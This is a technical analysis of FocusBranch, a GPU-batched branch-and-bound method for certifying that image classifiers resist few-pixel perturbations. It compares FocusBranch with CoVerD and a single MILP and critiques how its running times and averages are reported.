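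So if all the children are safe, their parent is safe too. Since the first node always contains the whole sparse ball, the procedure is sound if the MILP solver is sound. It is also complete if the solver is complete, because every split either shrinks S or raises the level. After finitely many splits, only boxes with t free pixels can remain, and the solver can decide each of them.

### Dropping nodes that have a safe parent

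Adding pixels one at a time creates many nodes, but FocusBranch can discard most of them without a query. The node {1, 2, 3} at level 3 has three possible parents at level 2: {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. It lies inside each of them, so a proof for any one parent also covers the child. FocusBranch therefore keeps a child only if the bounds failed on all its parents.

Suppose the bounds fail on the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, and succeed on all the others. The triple {1, 2, 3} remains because all three of its pairs failed, but {2, 3, 4} drops out because {3, 4} is safe. If we draw the failed pairs as lines between pixels, the remaining triples are the triangles.

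This rule saves a lot of work when few pairs fail. In an MNIST image, ten failed pairs have up to 7,820 children, but the same pairs, drawn as lines between pixels, can form at most ten triangles.

To apply the rule, FocusBranch has to finish one level before it starts the next. It generates children by adding only pixels numbered higher than those already in S, so each set appears once. Processing whole levels also allows large GPU batches of up to 4,000 nodes on fully connected networks and up to 200 on most convolutional ones.

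### Fixing positions one at a time in compressed sensing

Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing*, had already split a sparse set by fixing one position at a time. Compressed sensing recovers a vector that is mostly zeros from fewer measurements than it has entries. The researchers trained networks to identify the non-zero entries, and proved that the networks do so correctly for every vector with a given number of non-zeros.

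Before choosing how to split, FocusBranch computed bounds for 5,000 random subproblems. The bounds were much tighter when fewer patterns of non-zero entries remained possible, so it split on positions instead of on the signs of neurons. Splitting on positions also avoids the extra variables that β-CROWN tunes for every subproblem.

Bunel and colleagues create one subproblem for each possible position of the next non-zero entry, and set every entry they skip to zero. The more obvious split, on whether a given entry is zero, is lopsided because only a tenth of the 2.1 million ways to choose five entries out of 50 include any particular entry. Setting that entry to zero still leaves 1.9 million patterns. When all the positions are fixed and the bound still fails, they cut the widest input range in half instead of calling an exact solver.

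In the same situation, FocusBranch lets the skipped pixels change. Keeping them fixed would tighten the bounds slightly, but Deng and colleagues point out that each node would need its own list of fixed pixels and a child would lie inside only one of its parents. A proof for any other parent would not cover the child, so the pruning rule would save much less.

### Choosing the starting level

FocusBranch can start at any level from 0 to t. To choose one, it samples nodes at each level and records how often the bounds succeed and how long they take. On fully connected networks, it samples up to 20,000 nodes at each level l in which S has exactly l pixels. It also samples up to 800 nodes for each larger size of S, up to 200 pixels.

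For each starting level, the planner adds the predicted times for the first nodes, their refinements and all later levels. It can list every pixel at level 1 and every pair of pixels at level 2. From level 3, it can also use one of CoVerD's coverings, with the refinement sizes from Calzone's dynamic programming.

The predicted time for later levels depends on how many nodes survive pruning. If p is the success rate at level l − 1, the planner estimates the number of nodes at level l as

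C(v,l) × (1 − p)².

A node at level l survives only if the bounds fail on all l of its parents. If failures were independent, the exponent would be l. But failures probably cluster around the pixels to which the network is most sensitive, so more nodes survive than would if failures were independent. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is inaccurate but found that it works in practice.

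The following invented success rates show how much the total can vary. Both networks are tested on an MNIST image at t = 5, starting from level 0:

| Level | Nodes without pruning | Success rate, network A | Queries, network A | Success rate, network B | Queries, network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 784 | 90% | 784 | 50% | 784 |
| 2 | 306,936 | 99% | 3,070 | 90% | 76,734 |
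| 3 | 8.0 × 10⁷ | 99.9% | 8,001 | 98% | 800,080 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 99.99% | 15,622 | 99.5% | 6.2 million |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10¹² | not needed | 24,370 | not needed | 61 million |
| Total | | | 52,000 | | 68 million |

Certifying network A takes far fewer queries than any covering with 35-pixel blocks at level 5 would need. For network B, the planner would do better to start at level 5 with a covering such as CoVerD's 402,234 blocks of about 60 pixels, unless most of those blocks need long refinements.

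Random samples can miss rare failures, so FocusBranch first runs a short search from level 0. At each level it keeps the nodes with the worst bounds, up to 50 on fully connected networks, and splits only those. If this search finds a failure at level 3 or above, the planner limits coverings for that level to an average block size of 15 pixels. Without this limit, the planner might choose very large blocks and then have to refine many overlapping blocks around the few sets that fail.

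If the predicted time is more than twice the time limit, FocusBranch skips the image and counts it as unproved.

A later version also smooths the measured success rates by fitting a curve that falls as S grows and never quite reaches 100%. Without smoothing, when every sampled node of several sizes succeeds, the rates for those sizes are all 100%, so tiny differences in measured time determine the plan. Deng and colleagues' published results predate this change.

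### Why convolutional networks start at level t

The planner chose a starting level below t for 1,372 of the 1,599 cases that FocusBranch proved on fully connected networks, but for only 16 of the 1,200 on convolutional networks.

Deng and colleagues attribute this to the small windows that convolutional neurons read. If a neuron in the first layer reads 3 by 3 pixels, a block of 34 pixels scattered at random over an MNIST image misses its window about two thirds of the time. Only pixels in the block can change at level t, so most of these neurons keep their original values and need no relaxation.

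Below level t, at least one changed pixel can be anywhere. For each neuron, the bound assumes that pixel is at the most damaging point in the neuron's own window, which widens every neuron's interval. At t = 5 and level 2, three pixels can be anywhere, enough to fill a third of the window.

In a fully connected network, every first-layer neuron takes all 784 pixels as input, so perturbing even a small block of pixels affects every neuron in that layer. Allowing the few perturbed pixels to be anywhere in the image still loosens the bounds, but the difference is smaller.

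### Results on 13 networks

Deng and colleagues tested six fully connected networks with 384 to 1,536 neurons and seven convolutional ones, on a server with four H100 GPUs. Eight of the networks come from the CoVerD study. The other five are fully connected and were trained against sparse attacks, which generally makes proofs easier. The time limit was 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network.

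They used 100 images for most networks, and removed misclassified images and those with a known attack. For the largest MNIST network and the CIFAR-10 network, they used only ten images each and tested only t = 3. FocusBranch proved 2,799 of the 3,189 remaining cases:

| t | Cases | Proved | Share proved | Proofs that needed the MILP solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% | 6.0% |
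| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% | 8.4% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% | 2.7% |
| All | 3,189 | 2,799 | 87.8% | 7.4% |

Some of the 390 unproved cases may have attacks that nobody has found.

At t = 5, FocusBranch proved 641 of the 740 cases, while CoVerD proved 375 with the exact bounds and 100 with its original ones. The difference is larger on fully connected networks, where FocusBranch proved 367 of 421 cases and CoVerD with exact bounds proved 179. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch proved 274 of 319 cases and CoVerD with exact bounds proved 196. FocusBranch gains little from lower levels there, and its lead comes mainly from batching, which CoVerD does not support.

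The results also vary widely between networks. The times below are means over the proved cases at t = 5:

| Network | Neurons | Proved | Mean time (s) | Proved from a level below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, trained against sparse attacks | 384 | 70 of 73 | 5.4 | 70 |
| Fully connected, trained against sparse attacks | 512 | 52 of 57 | 17.8 | 52 |
| Fully connected, trained against sparse attacks | 1,024 | 70 of 79 | 48.0 | 70 |
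| Fully connected, trained against sparse attacks | 1,536 | 67 of 74 | 34.9 | 67 |
| Fully connected, trained against sparse attacks | 1,000 | 61 of 70 | 188.4 | 23 |
| Fully connected, from the CoVerD study | 1,000 | 47 of 68 | 192.4 | 8 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 69 of 73 | 133.8 | 0 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 67 of 67 | 49.4 | 1 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,504 | 72 of 76 | 185.3 | 0 |
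| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 34 of 49 | 169.3 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 4,504 | 32 of 54 | 304.8 | 0 |

The number of neurons predicts difficulty poorly. The network with 1,536 neurons took less than a fifth as long per proof as either network with 1,000. Deng and colleagues made one of the 1,000-neuron networks by retraining the other against sparse attacks, so the two have the same architecture. Retraining raised the share of proved cases from 69% to 87%, and FocusBranch started below level 5 more often on the retrained network.

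On the largest MNIST network, which has 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch proved eight of nine cases at t = 3, and CoVerD with exact bounds proved seven. On those seven, FocusBranch was 2.2 to 2.7 times as fast. It also proved four of five cases on the CIFAR-10 network.

Deng and colleagues also gave the whole sparse ball to the MILP solver as a single problem. On fully connected networks, across all four budgets, this proved 1,245 of 1,817 cases, while FocusBranch proved 1,599. A single MILP is therefore competitive on small fully connected networks, despite the extra binary variable for each pixel, but it proved no cases on convolutional networks.

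The FocusBranch paper left out auto_LiRPA, the library by Xu and colleagues, because it reported proofs for some images with known attacks. The library's code for sparse balls assumes that all inputs lie between 0 and 1, but some of the networks take rescaled inputs. The underlying method is sound, and without slope optimisation it gives the same bound as FocusBranch at level 0.

### Removing one kind of split

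Deng and colleagues measured what each kind of split contributes by disabling them in turn on the retrained 1,000-neuron network at t = 5. The full program proved 61 of 70 cases, compared with 49 when it always started at level 0 and only added pixels, and 56 when it always started at level 5 and used only coverings.

Choosing the level for each image produced the five additional proofs over the better of these variants. CoVerD with exact bounds also starts at level 5 and splits with coverings, but it proved only 31 cases. Batching probably accounts for most of the difference between 31 and 56, and so for much of the lead over CoVerD on this network.

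### How often the exact solver runs

FocusBranch called the MILP solver in 206 of its 2,799 proofs, or 7.4%. The share was 9.5% on fully connected networks and 4.5% on convolutional ones. These figures cover only proved cases, so the low share at t = 6 may mean that images that needed the solver were more likely to reach the time limit.

The program uses Gurobi, a commercial solver. In one test, on the 384-neuron network at t = 3, Deng and colleagues replaced Gurobi with α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2025. Verification was on average ten times slower with α,β-CROWN.

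A box with three free pixels on such a small network is a tiny problem. Gurobi may solve it in less time than α,β-CROWN needs to start its GPU-based search, even though Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems in one of the competition's sets. The result might be different on a larger network, where Gurobi has more undecided neurons to handle.

### Limits on network size and search

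Deng and colleagues state that FocusBranch can handle networks with thousands of neurons within practical limits on time and memory, but not the largest networks in use. To handle larger networks, they suggest combining it with tighter relaxations, which the node formula would allow.

FocusBranch is also slow to find attacks. It processes nodes level by level, so it may bound many nodes before it sends the first t-pixel box to the solver, the only step that can return an attack. Running a dedicated attack first, as Deng and colleagues did, removes many of the images that can be attacked. Overlapping blocks in the coverings still cause some repeated work, which the pruning rule does not prevent because it applies only to nodes in which S has exactly l pixels.

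## What the reported running times do and do not show

At t = 5, FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 cases, and CoVerD with exact bounds proved 375. Part of this gap comes from how FocusBranch divides up the sparse ball, and part from how it uses the GPUs. Both counts also depend on the time limit, on which images the experimenters left out and, for cases with running times near the limit, on chance.

### Three sets of conditions

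The table compares the CoVerD experiments in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's main experiments with exact bounds, and Deng and colleagues' experiments with FocusBranch.

| | CoVerD, 2024 | CoVerD with exact bounds, 2025 | FocusBranch, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | eight A100s | eight A100s | four H100s |
| Time limit per image | 5 hours | 5 hours | 30 minutes (1 hour for the largest network) |
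| Maximum GPU-hours per image | 40 | 40 | 2 (4 for the largest network) |
| Images per network | 10 on the hardest benchmarks | 10 | 100 (10 for two networks) |
| Images with known attacks | kept, reported separately | kept, reported separately | left out |
| Pixel budgets | t = 3 to 6 | largest t tested for each network, from 3 to 6 | t = 3 to 6 (only 3 for two networks) |

Speed-ups within one study are informative because they compare programs on the same images with the same limit. Multiplying speed-ups from different studies is misleading. CoVerD was 5.1 times as fast as Calzone at t = 5, exact bounds made CoVerD 3.16 times as fast, and FocusBranch was 2.9 times as fast as CoVerD with exact bounds on a single GPU. These figures multiply to about 47, but the first covers only t = 5, the second mixes budgets from three to six, and the third includes five networks that the earlier studies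 did not use.

The studies also calculate average speedups differently. For each network, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen divide the total time of the old version by that of the new one, so slow images dominate. Deng and colleagues take the geometric mean of the ratios for individual images, which gives every image equal weight. The two methods can give different results on the same data. In one run on the fully connected network at t = 4, the eight robust images took 910 minutes with the old bounds and 198 with the new ones, a ratio of 4.6. The geometric mean of the eight individual ratios is 5.4.

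Times from the two machines can be roughly compared because both studies ran CoVerD with exact bounds on the largest MNIST network at t = 3. On the seven images that finished in both, the four H100s took 15% to 19% longer than the eight A100s, so one H100 was about 1.7 times as fast as one A100. Thirty minutes on the H100 machine therefore correspond to about 26 minutes on the A100 machine, or about a twelfth of the earlier five-hour limit.

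A shorter time limit can change the result considerably. In the run at t = 4, both versions of CoVerD proved all eight robust images within five hours. With a 26-minute limit, the version with exact bounds would have proved six and the original version two. Deng and colleagues measured 82% for exact bounds on this network and budget, close to six out of eight.

Leaving out images with known attacks raises the share of images proved robust. At t = 6, this removed 238 of the 598 images that the fully connected networks classified correctly. FocusBranch proved 200 of the remaining 360 robust, which is 56% of those 360 but only 33% of all 598. The reported times also exclude the search for those attacks, which is needed to get an answer for every image.

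The CIFAR-10 comparison is less reliable than the others. Deng and colleagues could not run CoVerD with exact bounds and 50 solver processes on this network, so they used published times from the eight A100s and warned that the two sets of times are not directly comparable. They say the published runs used 50 processes, but Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen state that those runs used five. On one image, FocusBranch took 133 seconds with 50 processes, compared with 1,540 seconds for CoVerD. Verification on this network relies heavily on the solver, so the extra processes may explain much of the difference.

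### One GPU and no batching

Deng and colleagues reran both programs on one H100 without batching to separate the algorithm from its use of hardware. They kept the same time limits and tested t = 5 and 6, or t = 3 for the largest MNIST network and the CIFAR-10 network. FocusBranch proved 432 cases and CoVerD with exact bounds proved 352. FocusBranch was 2.9 times as fast on the 320 cases that both programs proved.

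That average hides a large difference between the two kinds of network. The counts below leave out CIFAR-10, where neither program proved anything on one GPU:

| | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| FocusBranch, four GPUs and batching | 567 | 449 |
| FocusBranch, one GPU | 292 | 140 |
| CoVerD with exact bounds, four GPUs | 249 | 264 |
| CoVerD with exact bounds, one GPU | 197 | 155 |
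| Speed-up of FocusBranch on shared cases, one GPU | 5.5 | 1.1 |

The advantage of starting below level t does not depend on batching for fully connected networks. On four networks trained against sparse attacks (384, 512, 1,024 and 1,536 neurons), FocusBranch proved 268 cases with one GPU, while CoVerD proved 201 with four GPUs.

On convolutional networks, FocusBranch does nearly the same work as CoVerD. It was 11.5 times as fast as CoVerD with full parallelism and 1.1 times as fast without it. Both programs used four GPUs in the parallel runs, so most of the difference comes from batching, which made FocusBranch roughly ten times as fast. A version of CoVerD that supported batching might be about as fast as FocusBranch on these networks.

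Which method proves more cases also depends on the choice of networks. On the eight networks from the CoVerD study, FocusBranch proved 146 cases on one GPU and CoVerD proved 159. On the five networks that Deng and colleagues added, all trained against sparse attacks, FocusBranch proved 286 and CoVerD 193. Starting at a lower level therefore helps most clearly on networks whose training made them easier to certify.

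The test put FocusBranch at somewhat of a disadvantage, because its planner had less information. For fully connected networks, the planner sampled 400 nodes instead of 20,000 at each level in which S has exactly l pixels, and it took a quarter as many samples of larger sets. CoVerD's planner still took its full sample. FocusBranch failed to prove 32 cases that CoVerD proved, but it had proved each of them within two minutes when run with full parallelism.

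The treatment of rounding errors could also favour FocusBranch. GPUPoly's allowance for these errors more than doubles the number of operations in CoVerD's queries. Deng and colleagues do not discuss rounding errors, and their soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic. If FocusBranch makes no such allowance, some of its speed comes from offering a weaker guarantee.

### Averages that leave out the failures

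The mean times that Deng and colleagues report cover only proved cases. On the fully connected network from the CoVerD study, this makes the growth with t look much too slow:

| t | Proved | Share proved | Mean over proved cases (s) | Mean with failures counted as 1,800 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91 of 91 | 100% | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 81 of 82 | 98.8% | 82.3 | 103 |
| 5 | 47 of 68 | 69.1% | 192.4 | 689 |
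| 6 | 13 of 59 | 22.0% | 401.1 | 1,492 |

The reported mean time roughly doubles from t = 5 to t = 6. But the mean at t = 6 covers only the 13 images that FocusBranch could prove within the limit, which are probably among the easiest. Their mean time at t = 5 was probably well below 192.4 seconds, so the time needed to prove them probably grew by a larger factor than the reported mean did.

The mean can even fall as the problem gets harder. On the 384-neuron network, the mean time for CoVerD with exact bounds fell from 90.5 seconds at t = 5 to 33.1 seconds at t = 6 because the slower images no longer counted towards it. The share of proved cases dropped from 51% to 31%.

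Comparisons between programs have the same problem. In the single-GPU test on the 512-neuron network at t = 5, FocusBranch was 4.7 times as fast as CoVerD on the cases both proved. Its reported mean time was still higher, at 275 seconds against CoVerD's 116, but it proved 38 cases and CoVerD only 26.

Restricting the comparison to shared cases fixes this, but it leaves out the 112 cases that only FocusBranch proved and the 32 that only CoVerD proved. The means are most comparable at t = 3, where both programs proved all cases on 11 of the 13 networks. On the fully connected network in the table, CoVerD with exact bounds averaged 232.2 seconds and FocusBranch with its batching averaged 4.7, making FocusBranch 49 times as fast on the same four GPUs.

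The last column of the table makes a simple correction by counting every failure as 1,800 seconds, the time limit. This gives a lower bound on the mean time to a proof, because every unfinished proof would have taken longer. But the mean can't exceed 1,800 seconds, so it also understates growth once most cases fail. Some solver comparisons count each failure as twice the limit, which would give 1,245 seconds at t = 5 and 2,895 at t = 6. The factor of two is arbitrary, and doubling the time limit would change both figures.

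The median needs no such penalty. At t = 5 more than half of the images finished, so the median is below 1,800 seconds and does not depend on how long the others would have taken. At t = 6 the median is above 1,800 seconds, but the experiment cannot establish how far above. Deng and colleagues also publish curves showing how many cases each program proves within any given time. These curves contain more information than the median and are a better basis for comparison than the means in the main table.

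None of these measures corrects for images dropping out when someone finds an attack. The number of cases in the table falls from 91 to 59, so each row describes a different set of images. To measure how running time grows with t, one could compare times on the 59 images that have no known attack at any of the four budgets. It would also help to report how many images each program proves robust, finds an attack for, or leaves undecided, since some undecided images may not be robust.

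### A single MILP does better than expected

The 1,245 fully connected cases that Deng and colleagues proved with a single MILP each cast doubt on the assumption that an exact solver cannot handle the whole sparse ball. Adding up their results for CoVerD with exact bounds gives almost the same number:

| t | Cases | CoVerD with exact bounds | FocusBranch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 545 | 545 | 545 |
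| 4 | 491 | 441 | 487 |
| 5 | 421 | 179 | 367 |
| 6 | 360 | 70 | 200 |
| All | 1,817 | 1,235 | 1,599 |

The mean over proved cases was 58.7 seconds for the MILP and 44.6 for FocusBranch. Weighting CoVerD's mean times by its numbers of proofs gives about 178 seconds. These averages cover different sets of cases, but the MILP at least looks competitive with CoVerD. Gurobi runs on CPUs, while the other two programs had four H100 GPUs.

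Deng and colleagues state that all tools had the same time limit, but they give few other details of the MILP runs. They do not report how many processor cores the solver used or how it obtained the intervals for the neurons. Tjeng and colleagues found that those intervals can greatly affect the running time. A difference of ten proofs between the MILP and CoVerD is too small to rank them.

The new MILP results go well beyond those of Calzone's MILP baseline, which failed to scale at t = 3. At least 209 of the new MILP's proofs must be for t = 5 or t = 6, because there are only 1,036 cases at t = 3 and t = 4 combined. CoVerD with exact bounds proved 249 cases at t = 5 and t = 6.

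The two findings may not conflict, because the MILP proved none of the 1,372 convolutional cases, and most of Calzone's test networks are convolutional. The fully connected networks in the new test are also small, and five of the six were trained against sparse attacks. Differences in the encoding, the intervals or the solver version could explain any remaining disagreement. Running the same MILP on Calzone's original benchmarks would show which of these matters.

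For a small fully connected network, a single MILP is thus a reasonable first attempt, especially without a GPU. It could also run on the CPUs while FocusBranch uses the GPUs. Running both might prove more images than either alone, but the published totals do not show how many more, because they do not identify which images each method proved.

Splitting the ball is essential for convolutional networks. Gurobi failed on the whole ball for these networks, but it could handle individual boxes with t free pixels when used within FocusBranch.

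### Results that change from run to run

Differences of a few proofs may disappear or reverse when someone repeats an experiment. On the retrained 1,000-neuron network at t = 5, FocusBranch first proved 15 cases on one GPU and CoVerD with exact bounds proved 18. In a second run with the same settings, FocusBranch proved 18 and CoVerD proved 12.

Deng and colleagues attribute this difference to noise in the planners' time measurements. Repeated runs of FocusBranch almost always chose the same starting level and first covering, and computed bounds at about the same speed. The difference most likely came from the sizes of the smaller blocks used after a failure. When several sizes have perfect success rates, the choice among them depends on measured query times.

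In the later version of FocusBranch, the smoothed success rate for blocks of k pixels at a given level is

p(k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b ln k)), with b ≤ 0.

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), therefore fall as a power of k or stay constant. The planner fits a and b to all the sampled sizes together, so when every sampled block succeeds at a few sizes, the estimated success rate there is no longer exactly 100%, as long as some blocks fail at other sizes.

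The later version also fits a straight line to the query times using the Theil–Sen method, which takes the median slope over all pairs of points and so is little affected by outliers. It leaves out the first size it samples because the GPU is still warming up. In repeated tests, this version always chose the same plan. The published counts predate this version. Even with a fixed plan, an image that finishes just before the time limit in one run can exceed it in another.

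Noise makes some of the smaller differences in the FocusBranch study hard to interpret. On the same retrained network, with full parallelism, choosing the level for each image gave only five more proofs than always starting at level 5. Noise of the size seen on one GPU could produce that gap, although fewer images may be close to the time limit when the program runs faster, so noise may change fewer results. FocusBranch's overall lead over CoVerD is far too large for noise to explain.

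CoVerD's random choices also make its running time vary. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen ran the original version three times on one robust image for ConvSmallPGD at t = 6, it took 14.6, 27.1 and 65.6 minutes. The version with exact bounds took between 2.9 and 3.0 minutes. The speed-up for this image therefore ranges from about 5 to 23 times, depending on which runs one compares.

### False proofs from auto_LiRPA

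A running time is useful only if the proof is correct. Deng and colleagues got false proofs from auto_LiRPA because the library applies a fixed input range of 0 to 1, whatever range the user specifies.

A common way to rescale MNIST images is to subtract 0.1307 from each pixel value and divide by 0.3081, so that black becomes −0.42 and white becomes 2.82. Suppose the margin is 2 − x, where x is the rescaled value of a pixel that starts out black. The margin starts at 2.42, and an attacker can lower it to −0.82 by turning the pixel white. Code that assumes x cannot exceed 1 computes a minimum margin of 1 and wrongly reports a proof of robustness.

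Replacing the fixed limits with the actual range of each input would correct the formula. Optimising the slopes of the relaxations does not cause the problem, since every allowed slope gives a valid bound.

An experimenter can quickly catch such errors by running the certifier on images with known attacks of at most t pixels and checking that it never reports a proof. Studies that leave these images out to save time lose this check, so it makes sense to run at least a small sample of them separately. A single false proof shows that the certifier's code is unsound, though passing the test does not establish that the certifier is sound.
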